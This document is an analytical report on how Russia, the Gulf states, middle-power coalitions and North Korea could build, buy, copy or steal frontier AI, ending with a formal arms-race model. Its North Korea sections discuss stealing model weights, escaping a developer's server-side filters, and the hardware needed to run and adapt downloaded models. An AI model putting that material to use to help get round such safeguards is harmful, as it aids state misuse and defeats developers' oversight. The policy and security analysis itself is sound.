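In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev thinks Russia has a more fundamental problem than sanctions. He argues that innovators everywhere threaten established elites. Where a small circle holds all the power and the courts are not independent, that circle can seize a successful company or use the state against it. Entrepreneurs then give up or leave, and technology stagnates. He cites Iran, where sanctions helped local versions of Amazon and Uber grow in the 2010s until members of the elite took them over.

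Kiselev's best Russian evidence concerns people who did well after leaving the country. Arkady Volozh, a founder of Yandex, set up Nebius in the Netherlands, and in 2025 it signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing. Kiselev thinks no company in Russia could have won that contract even without sanctions, because customers would not trust Russian state agencies to keep out of their data. In 2016 the American historian Loren Graham told a Russian audience that they wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning technology without the property rights and courts that support it.

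Fear of prosecution may add to the problem. Vladislav Inozemtsev, a Russian economist, told The Times that companies avoid new technology because a failed investment with state support can lead to charges of bribery or embezzlement (reported in Digi24's *De la primul om în spațiu la regres tehnologic*). Such caution would be especially harmful in frontier AI, because a laboratory that avoids failed experiments will learn very little.

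China's AI industry is evidence against Kiselev's claim that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are "destined for technological stagnation". He names DeepSeek in the same article among the products changing the world economy. Xi's government also interferes with AI companies and their staff, and Chinese courts offer little protection against the Party, but China has several laboratories within about a year of the frontier. The Soviet Union, which also gave private property little protection, built nuclear weapons and sent the first person into space.

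A narrower version of Kiselev's argument fits the present evidence better, because how a ruler treats companies and researchers seems to matter more than how much power he has. Chinese leaders have so far let rival companies raise private money, hire whom they like and profit from success in a huge market. China also spent 2.6% of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 0.94% in Russia. Kiselev could answer that China's progress will slow once the Party interferes more, and nobody can rule that out.

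Kiselev's theory also does not clearly separate the effects of bad institutions from those of the war. A well-governed Russia without Nvidia chips would struggle too, and Yandex built a world-ranked supercomputer under Putin. Yet Putin started the war that brought the sanctions and drove people away. Hymans made a similar point about Saddam's invasion of Kuwait. If Putin's unchecked decision caused the shortages, concentrated power is still part of the explanation, but because it led to war rather than because it slowly discouraged entrepreneurs.

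### Drones and other military uses

Russia does much better with military AI than with general-purpose models. CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that Russia builds practical applications on open-weight models from abroad rather than competing for frontier AI. Russia's armed forces concentrate on tasks such as recognising objects in video and combining data from several sensors, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*.

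These tasks suit a country with few chips. A model that helps a drone recognise a tank can be small enough to run on a cheap onboard computer, and a modest cluster can train it. The war gives the Russian army video and sensor data that few other armies have, and soldiers quickly find out whether a new version works. Small computers and individual processors are also easier to smuggle than the racks of matched chips needed to train a frontier model.

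Russia's military AI still depends on foreign hardware. CSIS found that China supplied less than 9% of the AI-enabling components it examined, and that commercially available Western technology remained decisive despite sanctions. Bendett says Russian developers rely on Nvidia chips and hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi.

The army also competes with Sber and Yandex for people and money. *“Sovereign” Means Military* (T-invariant, 2025) describes the war as hindering Russian AI in general while speeding up military models, for which "no expense is spared". Russia's internet censor has also allocated about $30 million for domestic control, to a machine-learning system that filters traffic. That is roughly as much as all Russian AI companies raised from venture investors in 2024.

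## The Gulf monarchies and the middle powers

Unlike Putin, the rulers of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can legally buy American AI chips, but the US government sets the conditions and can change them. These rulers have money, land and energy and can commit them quickly, but few of their citizens have trained a large model. Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India have many good researchers, but no leader can commit all their chips and budgets to one project.

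### Chips in the Emirates

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, which leads the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). So he can decide what G42 builds, but not how many chips it gets. In October 2025 the Trump administration approved exports to American companies in the Emirates, such as Oracle, but not to G42, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported. A month later the administration approved the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

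There seems to be no public count of how many advanced chips were running in the Emirates by late 2026. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in May that the first batch had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the part of the campus meant for OpenAI, were almost finished. But in late October The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said it was unclear how far the work had got, and everything beyond Stargate's first gigawatt was still only planned.

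The approved chips would be enough for a serious training run. By Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so G42's 35,000 would equal nearly 90,000 H100s. They could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about five and a half months if all of them had been delivered, installed in one cluster and used for nothing else. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power about 86,000 chips at the ratio Humain expects for similar hardware. That is nearly as many as OpenAI used to train Astra, but OpenAI would again be the laboratory using them.

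The Emirates' main advantage is speed, because state-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, whereas an American developer can wait years for a grid connection. Supplying enough power is still a large task. The National calculates that Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and that the full campus would use the equivalent of a quarter of current national consumption.

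### What Washington requires

The US Commerce Department made the 2025 sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", partly to keep the chips away from China. G42 had already promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain had promised not to buy Huawei's equipment. In February 2026 G42 announced a plan to track its chips and verify who was using them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that an American official told Congress the plan could give policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters in the Emirates. The plan was voluntary, but G42 was unlikely to get more chips if it refused this kind of supervision.

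Under a July 2026 rule, approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates no longer need individual licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) says these buyers include Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American ones. The Emirati companies are G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, and Middle East AI News names the American ones as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anyone else in the country still needs a licence, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule on rented computing kept that requirement.

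The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or persuade the Commerce Department to renew it. Export lawyers had never seen such a clause and did not know what it meant, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. If G42 became American, it would lose much of its appeal to foreign governments. It now offers them computing outside the reach of American law, but American courts can order American companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

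Tahnoun has some leverage too. Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake, which both have influence in Washington, own shares in G42, and Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One political economist expects Abu Dhabi to keep its special status without restructuring the companies, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). That seems likely while relations are good. The deadline does not apply to government agencies, so the ruler could apparently import chips through a ministry. But an American president who wanted to stop him could have the rule rewritten.

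### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location, near an air base that American troops use.

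Emirati officials then began to redesign the campus. The Straits Times reported in September that they were likely to spread everything after the first phase over several sites, put some of it underground and add air defences. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would protect the country's cloud services better than its ability to train models. A large training run needs its chips close together, so a ruler who scatters them may no longer be able to train a frontier model. Even a state with strong air defences is at risk, as Russia's Yandex lost its supercomputers to drones in October.

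### Saudi Arabia

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, and the state controls both of its owners. The sovereign wealth fund holds 51%, and the oil company Aramco took the other 49% in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain plans to have three gigawatts of data centres by 2030, but its firm orders are much smaller. In October it expanded its agreement with Nvidia to about 27,000 chips, with about 6,000 due by the end of 2026 and the rest from mid-2027 (EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026)). The first 6,000 would take more than two and a half years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

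Humain has also reserved 50 of the 84 megawatts in that order for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At another site, Arkady Volozh's cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts. Humain's chief executive says he wants to rely less on money from shareholders. So even a crown prince with an oil fund seeks paying customers, and the chips he rents to them can't be used to train a Saudi model.

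Qatar, too, would own only some of the chips it hosts. In November 2026 Washington approved 300,000 chips for the country, far more than it had approved for G42 or Humain a year earlier. Up to 200,000 are for data centres owned by American companies, and the rest are for Qatar's state AI company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

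### Models made in the Gulf

The Emirates has trained models since before the present rush for chips. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in 2023. It had 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took

$$6\times(180\times10^{9})\times(3.5\times10^{12}) \approx 3.8\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

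That is less than 1% of what xAI used for Grok 4 two years later. The earlier model was one of the best open-weight models when it came out, but it did not match GPT-4.

The Emirates has also produced Jais, an Arabic and English model from Core42, and K2 Think, from Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, Cabral (2026) took both models as signs that the country could compete in AI. The AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the Emirates exported its work so that countries that could not build such models could use it. The first version of K2 Think, from September 2025, was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 with further training. It had 32 billion parameters and did well in mathematics for its size. Humain's ALLaM, which had 34 billion parameters in its 2025 version, specialises in Arabic. These are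 useful regional products, but nobody has shown that any of them is close to the general-purpose frontier.

Foreigners did much of this work. Core42's parent developed Jais with the American chip company Cerebras, and the university recruited its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon. High salaries can attract such people, but a ruler has little control over a foreign researcher with job offers from California. OpenAI has also signed four agreements with Abu Dhabi bodies to bring its tools into government, energy and investment, according to WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026). If a ministry can use OpenAI's latest model, it has little practical reason to wait for a weaker Emirati one.

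### The Oxford blueprint

The middle powers lack a ruler who could decide for all of them. The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, proposes that they build frontier models together. Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, think a mid-sized country probably cannot do this alone. They argue that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, so ten countries can share one training bill.

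By their figures, the known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States totalled 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, enough if pooled to do a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. But the machines are in several countries and have different owners, and the blueprint accepts that chips work better when they are concentrated. It therefore relies on new sites. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already has 24,000 GPUs, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

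Half a million chips as fast as the GB300 would equal about 1.25 million H100s, which is ample for one large training run. But OpenAI alone could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. So the blueprint's claim is right if it means producing a single model that would have led the field in 2025. Staying near the frontier is much harder and, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, would probably take far more investment. The plan also assumes that American companies will keep selling Europe the chips.

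The blueprint proposes to "call home" leading researchers with good salaries, large clusters and a mission they could be proud of. It cites the count of 87 among the 100 most-cited researchers, but this doesn't show who can run a frontier training project or who would move. Few of the Chinese-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced went home, so national origin alone seems to be a weak reason to return. A more responsible project might attract some of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though joining a project set up to catch the leading developers would seem inconsistent with wanting those developers to slow down.

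Abecassis and colleagues propose running the project from a few central sites, with managers who can make quick decisions under the members' oversight. They cite the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as evidence that states can share large technical projects. But both had years to develop, whereas a frontier model can become outdated while its sponsors are still negotiating.

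### Leicht's $500 billion moonshot

In June 2026 the American government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models. In *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, took this as a sign that allies could not rely on American AI. He estimated that a real alternative would cost about $500 billion over four years, but warned that his numbers might be off by a lot.

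| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Public support, such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned compute for the first period | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | $25 billion |
| Energy | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

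Leicht's compute estimate is far above the blueprint's projection of about $21 billion for a single leading cluster in 2028 because it covers everything a laboratory would need over four years, including experiments. That makes it the better guide to what a government would have to pay. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would come to $200 billion if continued for four years.

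His staffing plan has about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff. He budgets $10 billion for the senior researchers, but 150 people at $5–8 million a year would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. This error hardly affects the total, and it matters less than his reason for paying so much, which is that people from the leading laboratories bring their employers' unpublished methods with them. He thinks this may soon stop working as laboratories give each employee access to fewer secrets and let AI agents do more of the work.

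Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be valuable members, but he doubts they could be relied on to join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Washington could also offer any one member better access to chips in return for leaving. He would therefore make members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and sites in advance.

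He does not expect governments to agree to this plan, writing that "in the real world, none of this will happen". He still prefers that middle powers negotiate access to American models and become good at using them. He also uses the essay to argue that most talk of sovereign AI is unserious.

Leicht disagrees most sharply with the blueprint about the value of partial success. Abecassis and colleagues think that even a project that missed the frontier would leave its members with trained people, data and infrastructure. Leicht thinks a project that always trails the leaders is a poor use of public money. He argues that countries can import better models if the United States keeps selling access, and that an inferior model won't protect them if it stops. This overlooks short interruptions like the one in June. A hospital or tax office that lost its American model for a month would benefit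 from a domestic one, even if it were a year old. A project that trails the leaders could therefore be good insurance, as long as its sponsors did not pay as much as a frontier model would cost.

### What Mistral has achieved

Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and it is Europe's best-known developer of large models. Abecassis and colleagues describe its performance as "below but comparable to" the frontier, at a lower cost. Leicht, however, judges that neither Mistral nor Cohere, its Canadian counterpart, has come close to parity. He would absorb their teams into the new project and drop their brands.

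Leicht wrote before Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, but the scale of the company's earlier work supports his view. Mistral trained the previous version, Large 3, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At ordinary efficiency, a training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken about 13 years on that cluster, and 16 months on one with ten times as many chips. Clever design like DeepSeek's can close only part of such a gap.

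The other middle powers have different strengths. Britain has DeepMind's headquarters and many of its researchers, but Google owns the company, so a prime minister could not simply direct its work. South Korea has LG's models and makes much of the memory that AI chips need. Japan supplies important materials and equipment for chipmaking, and India has a great many researchers, but Stanford HAI listed no notable model from either country in 2025. Leicht's coalition does not include India, although a former scientific adviser to the Indian government helped write the blueprint.

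### Can a middle power be independent?

To be independent across the whole supply chain, a state would have to make its own chips, build its own data centres and train its own models. Only the United States and China could plausibly do this, and neither has yet. American companies rely on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. China is trying to replace all of these but still lacks enough fast memory.

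The blueprint therefore recommends concentrating on models and accepting some dependence on foreign hardware. Leicht wants to make the dependence mutual. If Washington cut off the project's chips, members would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. Nvidia needs those supplies, so it would have a reason to lobby for the project. The threat could work, but if members carried it out, ASML would lose some of its main customers and the coalition would have fewer finished chips to buy. The Dutch government would have to accept these losses for a laboratory that might be in another country.

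### A monarch or a coalition

Tahnoun can decide in one conversation where to put a data centre and who pays for it, questions that European governments might debate for years. But he cannot order Nvidia to deliver, and an American official may decide in April 2027 whether G42 keeps its easy access to chips. He also depends on foreign staff for technical judgement. If they told him that an Emirati frontier model was years away, he would have few independent experts at home to check with.

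A coalition would have more of those experts and some leverage over suppliers, but its members would struggle to agree. Each would want jobs and data centres at home, and any election could bring in a government that regretted the expense. Leicht proposes that each member have a senior official to deal with the laboratory and keep politicians out of its technical work, much as Nie Rongzhen protected China's bomb scientists. But these officials would have to satisfy at least a dozen leaderships, while Nie had to satisfy only one.

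In theory, Gulf money and European researchers would suit each other. Leicht would let outside states help pay for the European project in exchange for guaranteed access, though without full votes. But Gulf investors can get a share in frontier AI sooner by investing in an existing company than by waiting for Europe to choose a site. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026.

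## North Korea: what a state with few chips could obtain

Kim Jong Un can't buy into an American laboratory as Abu Dhabi did, and the US government is very unlikely to approve AI chips for North Korea. But he has some money. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026) reports that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024. The figure comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries formed after Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations' monitoring panel in 2024.

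That sum would easily pay for Grok 4's final training run, though perhaps not for the rest of its development. The regime also has other uses for the money, especially nuclear weapons research, according to AP's *North Korea has stolen billions in cryptocurrency and tech firm salaries*. Kim's bigger problem is that he could hardly buy 100,000 AI chips in secret, or find anyone in North Korea who has used that many. He has a much better chance of copying an advanced model than of building one.

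### Old chips and small projects

A South Korean state think tank, whose findings ISW summarises, named three foreign chips that North Korea uses for AI and military work: Nvidia's Tesla P100 (a data-centre chip from 2016), Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2070 (a gaming card from 2018) and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 (a phone processor). By Nvidia's specifications, a P100 is about a fiftieth as fast as an H100. A thousand P100s would take about 2,000 years to do a training run the size of Grok 4's.

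North Korea may well have better chips than these. The same think tank reported that the country gets export-controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in China and elsewhere. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* describes North Korean trading companies shipping in computers and parts, but relies on a single unnamed source. Smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China, so it is plausible that a few hundred have reached Pyongyang. A few hundred chips would not improve Kim's chances of training a frontier model, but would help him a lot in running one.

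North Korean programmers have worked on AI for decades, including on small projects that need few chips. In 1998 they developed Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), from the Stimson Center's specialist website 38 North, also describes published studies of nuclear reactors and a 2022 wargame simulation that used reinforcement learning.

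North Korea's AI researchers have some foreign contacts, despite a 2016 Security Council resolution that prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with the country. They worked with colleagues from institutions in at least 12 countries, according to Daum News' *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*. The head of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said that the country was sending students and researchers to Russia and elsewhere, but that sanctions were a significant obstacle (The Moscow Times, 2025). A defector said in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* that the latest AI also requires internet access and powerful hardware. Russia can help train people, but it is short of chips itself.

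Kim's reported remarks on AI are mostly about weapons. At a test of attack drones in September 2025, he ordered officials to speed up the use of AI and expand mass production, according to TRT World's *Kim oversees North Korea attack drone test, pushes AI advancement*. In February 2026, he claimed that a new rocket launcher used AI (ISW, 2026). Outsiders can't check how much AI these weapons contain. But drones need only small models, as Russia's do, so Kim wouldn't need a large one to get what he ordered at the drone test.

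His army is also learning from the war in Ukraine. *The DPRK's War Dividend in Ukraine* (Swanström, Szepanski and Huard, 2026) concludes that North Korea's support for Russia has brought it technical know-how and faster weapons development.

### What the hackers use

The best-documented North Korean use of AI relies on foreign models. The regime has IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send money home. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes how these workers use language models to write applications and suggest answers during interviews. According to one investigator's unpublished observations, on the day one of these workers had an interview with an AI organisation, about 20 other companies showed interest in hiring him for AI development jobs.

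Most of the workers are at foreign companies to earn money, but some have permission to steal their employers' technology. 38 North suggests that they could bring skills and stolen material back to places like Research Center 227, a new AI unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency. This gives Kim recent experience that his universities can't provide. But some of these workers are among his most useful AI staff, and he would lose their income if he called them home to build a model.

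In August 2026, Genians, a South Korean security company, reported on logs from a server used by Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for the same intelligence agency. The hackers had installed three programs for running downloaded models and set one up to answer questions using a collection of documents. They had also saved Korean-language tutorials on machine learning and used ChatGPT. Genians found no sign that they had trained a model or adjusted an existing one.

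This is one vendor's account of one group, and other units may be further ahead. Still, it suggests that skilled, state-backed hackers were learning from blog posts how to use other people's models. They had a good reason to run a model themselves, because OpenAI can read what a user types into ChatGPT and close the account.

### Running and adapting a downloaded model

Memory is the main obstacle to running a large model. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, and the chips need to hold all of them to answer quickly. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding to four bits, or half a byte, usually costs only a little accuracy. With an allowance of 20% for the text the model is working on, the four-bit version needs

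$$10^{12}\ \text{parameters}\times 0.5\ \text{bytes}\times 1.2 = 600\ \text{GB}$$

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so eight of them, which fit in one standard server, are enough.

| Bits per parameter | Memory needed | H100s (80 GB) | P100s (16 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,400 GB | 30 | 150 |
| 8 | 1,200 GB | 15 | 75 |
| 4 | 600 GB | 8 | 38 |

The P100s could hold the model too, but they would run it very slowly because they are old and would constantly have to pass data to each other. Eight H100s and their cooling need only about ten kilowatts, so electricity is no obstacle either.

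Training Kimi K2.5 takes far more computing than running it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model. At ordinary efficiency, that is about 168,000 chip-days, so the server that can run the model would have needed 57 years to train it.

Running a model for many people also takes many chips. If the server produces 2,000 tokens a second in total, as a rough guess, it could serve 100 users at once at 20 tokens a second each, enough for a hacking unit or a weapons institute. A million simultaneous users, or a million autonomous AI agents, would need 10,000 such servers containing 80,000 H100s in total, nearly as many chips as a frontier training run uses.

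Adapting a model takes more hardware than running it but less than training one from scratch. To change every weight, the training program also has to store how each one should change and a record of earlier changes. This takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 GB for a trillion-parameter model, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s before processing any text. Other methods need much less memory because they leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones. A North Korean institute with one or two good servers could probably teach a model the country's terminology and politics this way, much as Russian developers adapt Chinese models.

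### How far open models trail

North Korea could download Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Grok 4 scored 147, a tie given the uncertainty, though xAI used about 86 times as much compute for it as went into Kimi K2.5. North Korea would need centuries to train Grok 4, but about six months after its release, anyone with a suitable server could run an equally good model.

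In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure may therefore understate the gap. The gap also seems to be larger in cyber capabilities, the field that matters most to North Korea. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in that field.

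### Stealing the weights

A thief could get a model that its developer never meant to publish. In a 2024 report for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how laboratories could prevent such theft. They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company.

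*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the security levels. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop more advanced criminal groups or disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant to protect a laboratory that a state has made a priority target. The speaker said that laboratories do not publish which level they have reached, and that some model weights were still on researchers' own computers.

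Nobody outside the companies can say how far security has improved since RAND's study. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which describes what level 5 would require, appeared only in May 2026, so probably no laboratory had reached that level by then. North Korea may not need the abilities of the best state attackers. In February 2025 its hackers stole $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). But an exchange is a different kind of target, and North Korea is not publicly known to have stolen a frontier model.

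A stolen model would also lose much of its value quickly. If recent lags continue, a free model will match it about four months after its release, or six to seven months for cyberattacks. An unreleased model would stay ahead for longer. The thief would also avoid any filters that the company runs on its own servers, which matters most for a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. A lead of several months could be very valuable to a regime that funds itself partly by hacking, but for most other purposes Kim could wait for a free model.

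In a later study, RAND points out that a laboratory's know-how is much harder to contain than its model weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people. A North Korean employed under a false name could therefore pick up some of it. Stealing all of it would be harder than stealing the weights, because he would see only his own part of the work and could not bring his colleagues to North Korea.

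### What the copy leaves out

A North Korean team would have the finished model but not its developers' knowledge of which experiments failed and what to try next. The team could adapt the model but would probably struggle to make it much better, which would leave Kim dependent on foreign laboratories for every major improvement.

A copied model soon falls behind newer ones. In April 2026, three months after Kimi K2.5 came out, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 11 points higher than it on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot released a successor that month, which scored three points higher than K2.5. North Korea can replace an ageing copy for free as long as Chinese companies publish their best models, though China's draft export controls could end that. To replace a stolen model, it would have to steal again, and the laboratory may have improved its security by then.

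How much a model's age matters depends on its use. A model that can sort stolen documents or help with reactor calculations will still be able to do so in five years, but one that searches for software flaws becomes less useful as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws.

A good enough copy might itself supply the missing expertise by teaching North Korean engineers, writing their training software and finding out why a run had failed. If AI could also replace researchers, Kim might need very few people of his own. This is a serious possibility, and it would weaken the argument that tacit knowledge protects the leading laboratories. Even now, a model that answers questions in Korean must be more useful for learning than the blog posts on Kimsuky's server.

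Kim would still lack the chips to act on the copy's advice. The copy might propose a thousand good experiments, but one server would take years to run them. OpenAI could give an equally good model access to more than a million H100-equivalents. Kim's engineers would also have to judge whether the advice was right. A capable copy could help North Korea much more in fields where it already has the equipment, such as hacking and missile design, than in catching up in AI.

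### The comparison with the bomb

North Korea's bomb project also looked hopeless for a long time. By Hymans's count it took 29 years to succeed, and in August 2026 Trump said the country had 57 warheads (ISW 2026). Through three generations, the Kim family put up with sanctions, kept paying for the project, and became good at smuggling and learning from foreigners. All of this would help with AI if Kim cared about it as much, but so far he seems not to. In May 2026 he wrote the central role of nuclear weapons into the constitution, according to ISW's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), and AI has no comparable status.

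Other causes of North Korea's nuclear success don't apply to AI. The country mines its own uranium and learned to make bomb material at home, but it can't make AI chips and would have to smuggle in new ones every few years. It also needed only a few dozen bombs to deter an attack, and they were still worth having after 29 years, which would not be true of a frontier model. But the models Kim can download keep getting better without any work by his own scientists, which gives him another reason to be patient about AI.

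## Leaders or staff: who the actors in an AI arms race are

Kim can order a North Korean institute to do almost anything, but his AI can only be as good as the foreign companies' work it copies. Other leaders depend more on company heads and researchers in their own countries, or on a foreign supplier. The table compares what each leader can do with how other people can obstruct them.

| Leader | Can start and fund | Can stop | Can seize | Who can delay, refuse or leave |
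|---|---|---|---|---|
| American president | Purchases of existing models; a state project if Congress pays | Chip exports and the government's own use of a model; probably not a company's training run | A company, but only if Congress passes a law and pays for it | Company heads can refuse terms and sue; researchers can join a rival |
| Xi | State institutes, computing centres, support for chosen companies | Sales of companies, exports of models, chip imports, staff travel | Probably any company in China | Company heads choose most models; engineers can hide bad news; researchers abroad can stay there |
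| Putin | Projects at Sber and state institutes, on a tight budget | Almost any Russian project | Russian companies and their few chips | Foreign suppliers can refuse chips; many of the best staff have already left |
| Gulf rulers | Data centres, very quickly | State companies' projects, and electricity for foreign ones | Buildings and chips on their soil, but not OpenAI's researchers | Washington can withhold chips; foreign researchers can go home |
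| Middle-power governments | A share of a joint project | Their own share, which might sink the project | Some computing power at home | Other members can withdraw; researchers can choose American companies |
| Kim | Small projects, and theft abroad | Anything inside the country | Everything inside the country, including very few AI chips | Foreign developers can stop publishing models; workers abroad might defect |

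In the United States and China, company heads decide most of what gets built, though Xi could overrule them and an American president mostly cannot. In Russia, German Gref chooses what Sber trains, but foreign chipmakers and the developers of open-weight models largely determine how advanced those models can be. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoun shares decision-making power with the US Commerce Department. Nobody yet has the authority to make decisions for the middle powers as a group.

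The authoritarian leaders are much better at stopping things, such as the sale of Manus, than at producing advanced AI. The entries on seizure are the least certain, because no leader has yet taken over a leading laboratory and tried to keep it at the frontier.

### The race model

Arguments about an arms race usually leave out these differences and treat each side as one person. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this view into a short mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can speed up by skimping on safety.

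Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking more risks.

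Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. At the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice, the gain equals the cost:

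$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More rivals lower *s* because each team then expects to lose and so has less to fear from making its own AI dangerous.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

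| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more information both raise the danger here. Information raises it because a team that knows where it stands can tell when cutting corners will benefit it. Less enmity lowers the danger. If *e* falls to 0.5, the two-team figures drop from 33% and 42% to 19% and 23%.

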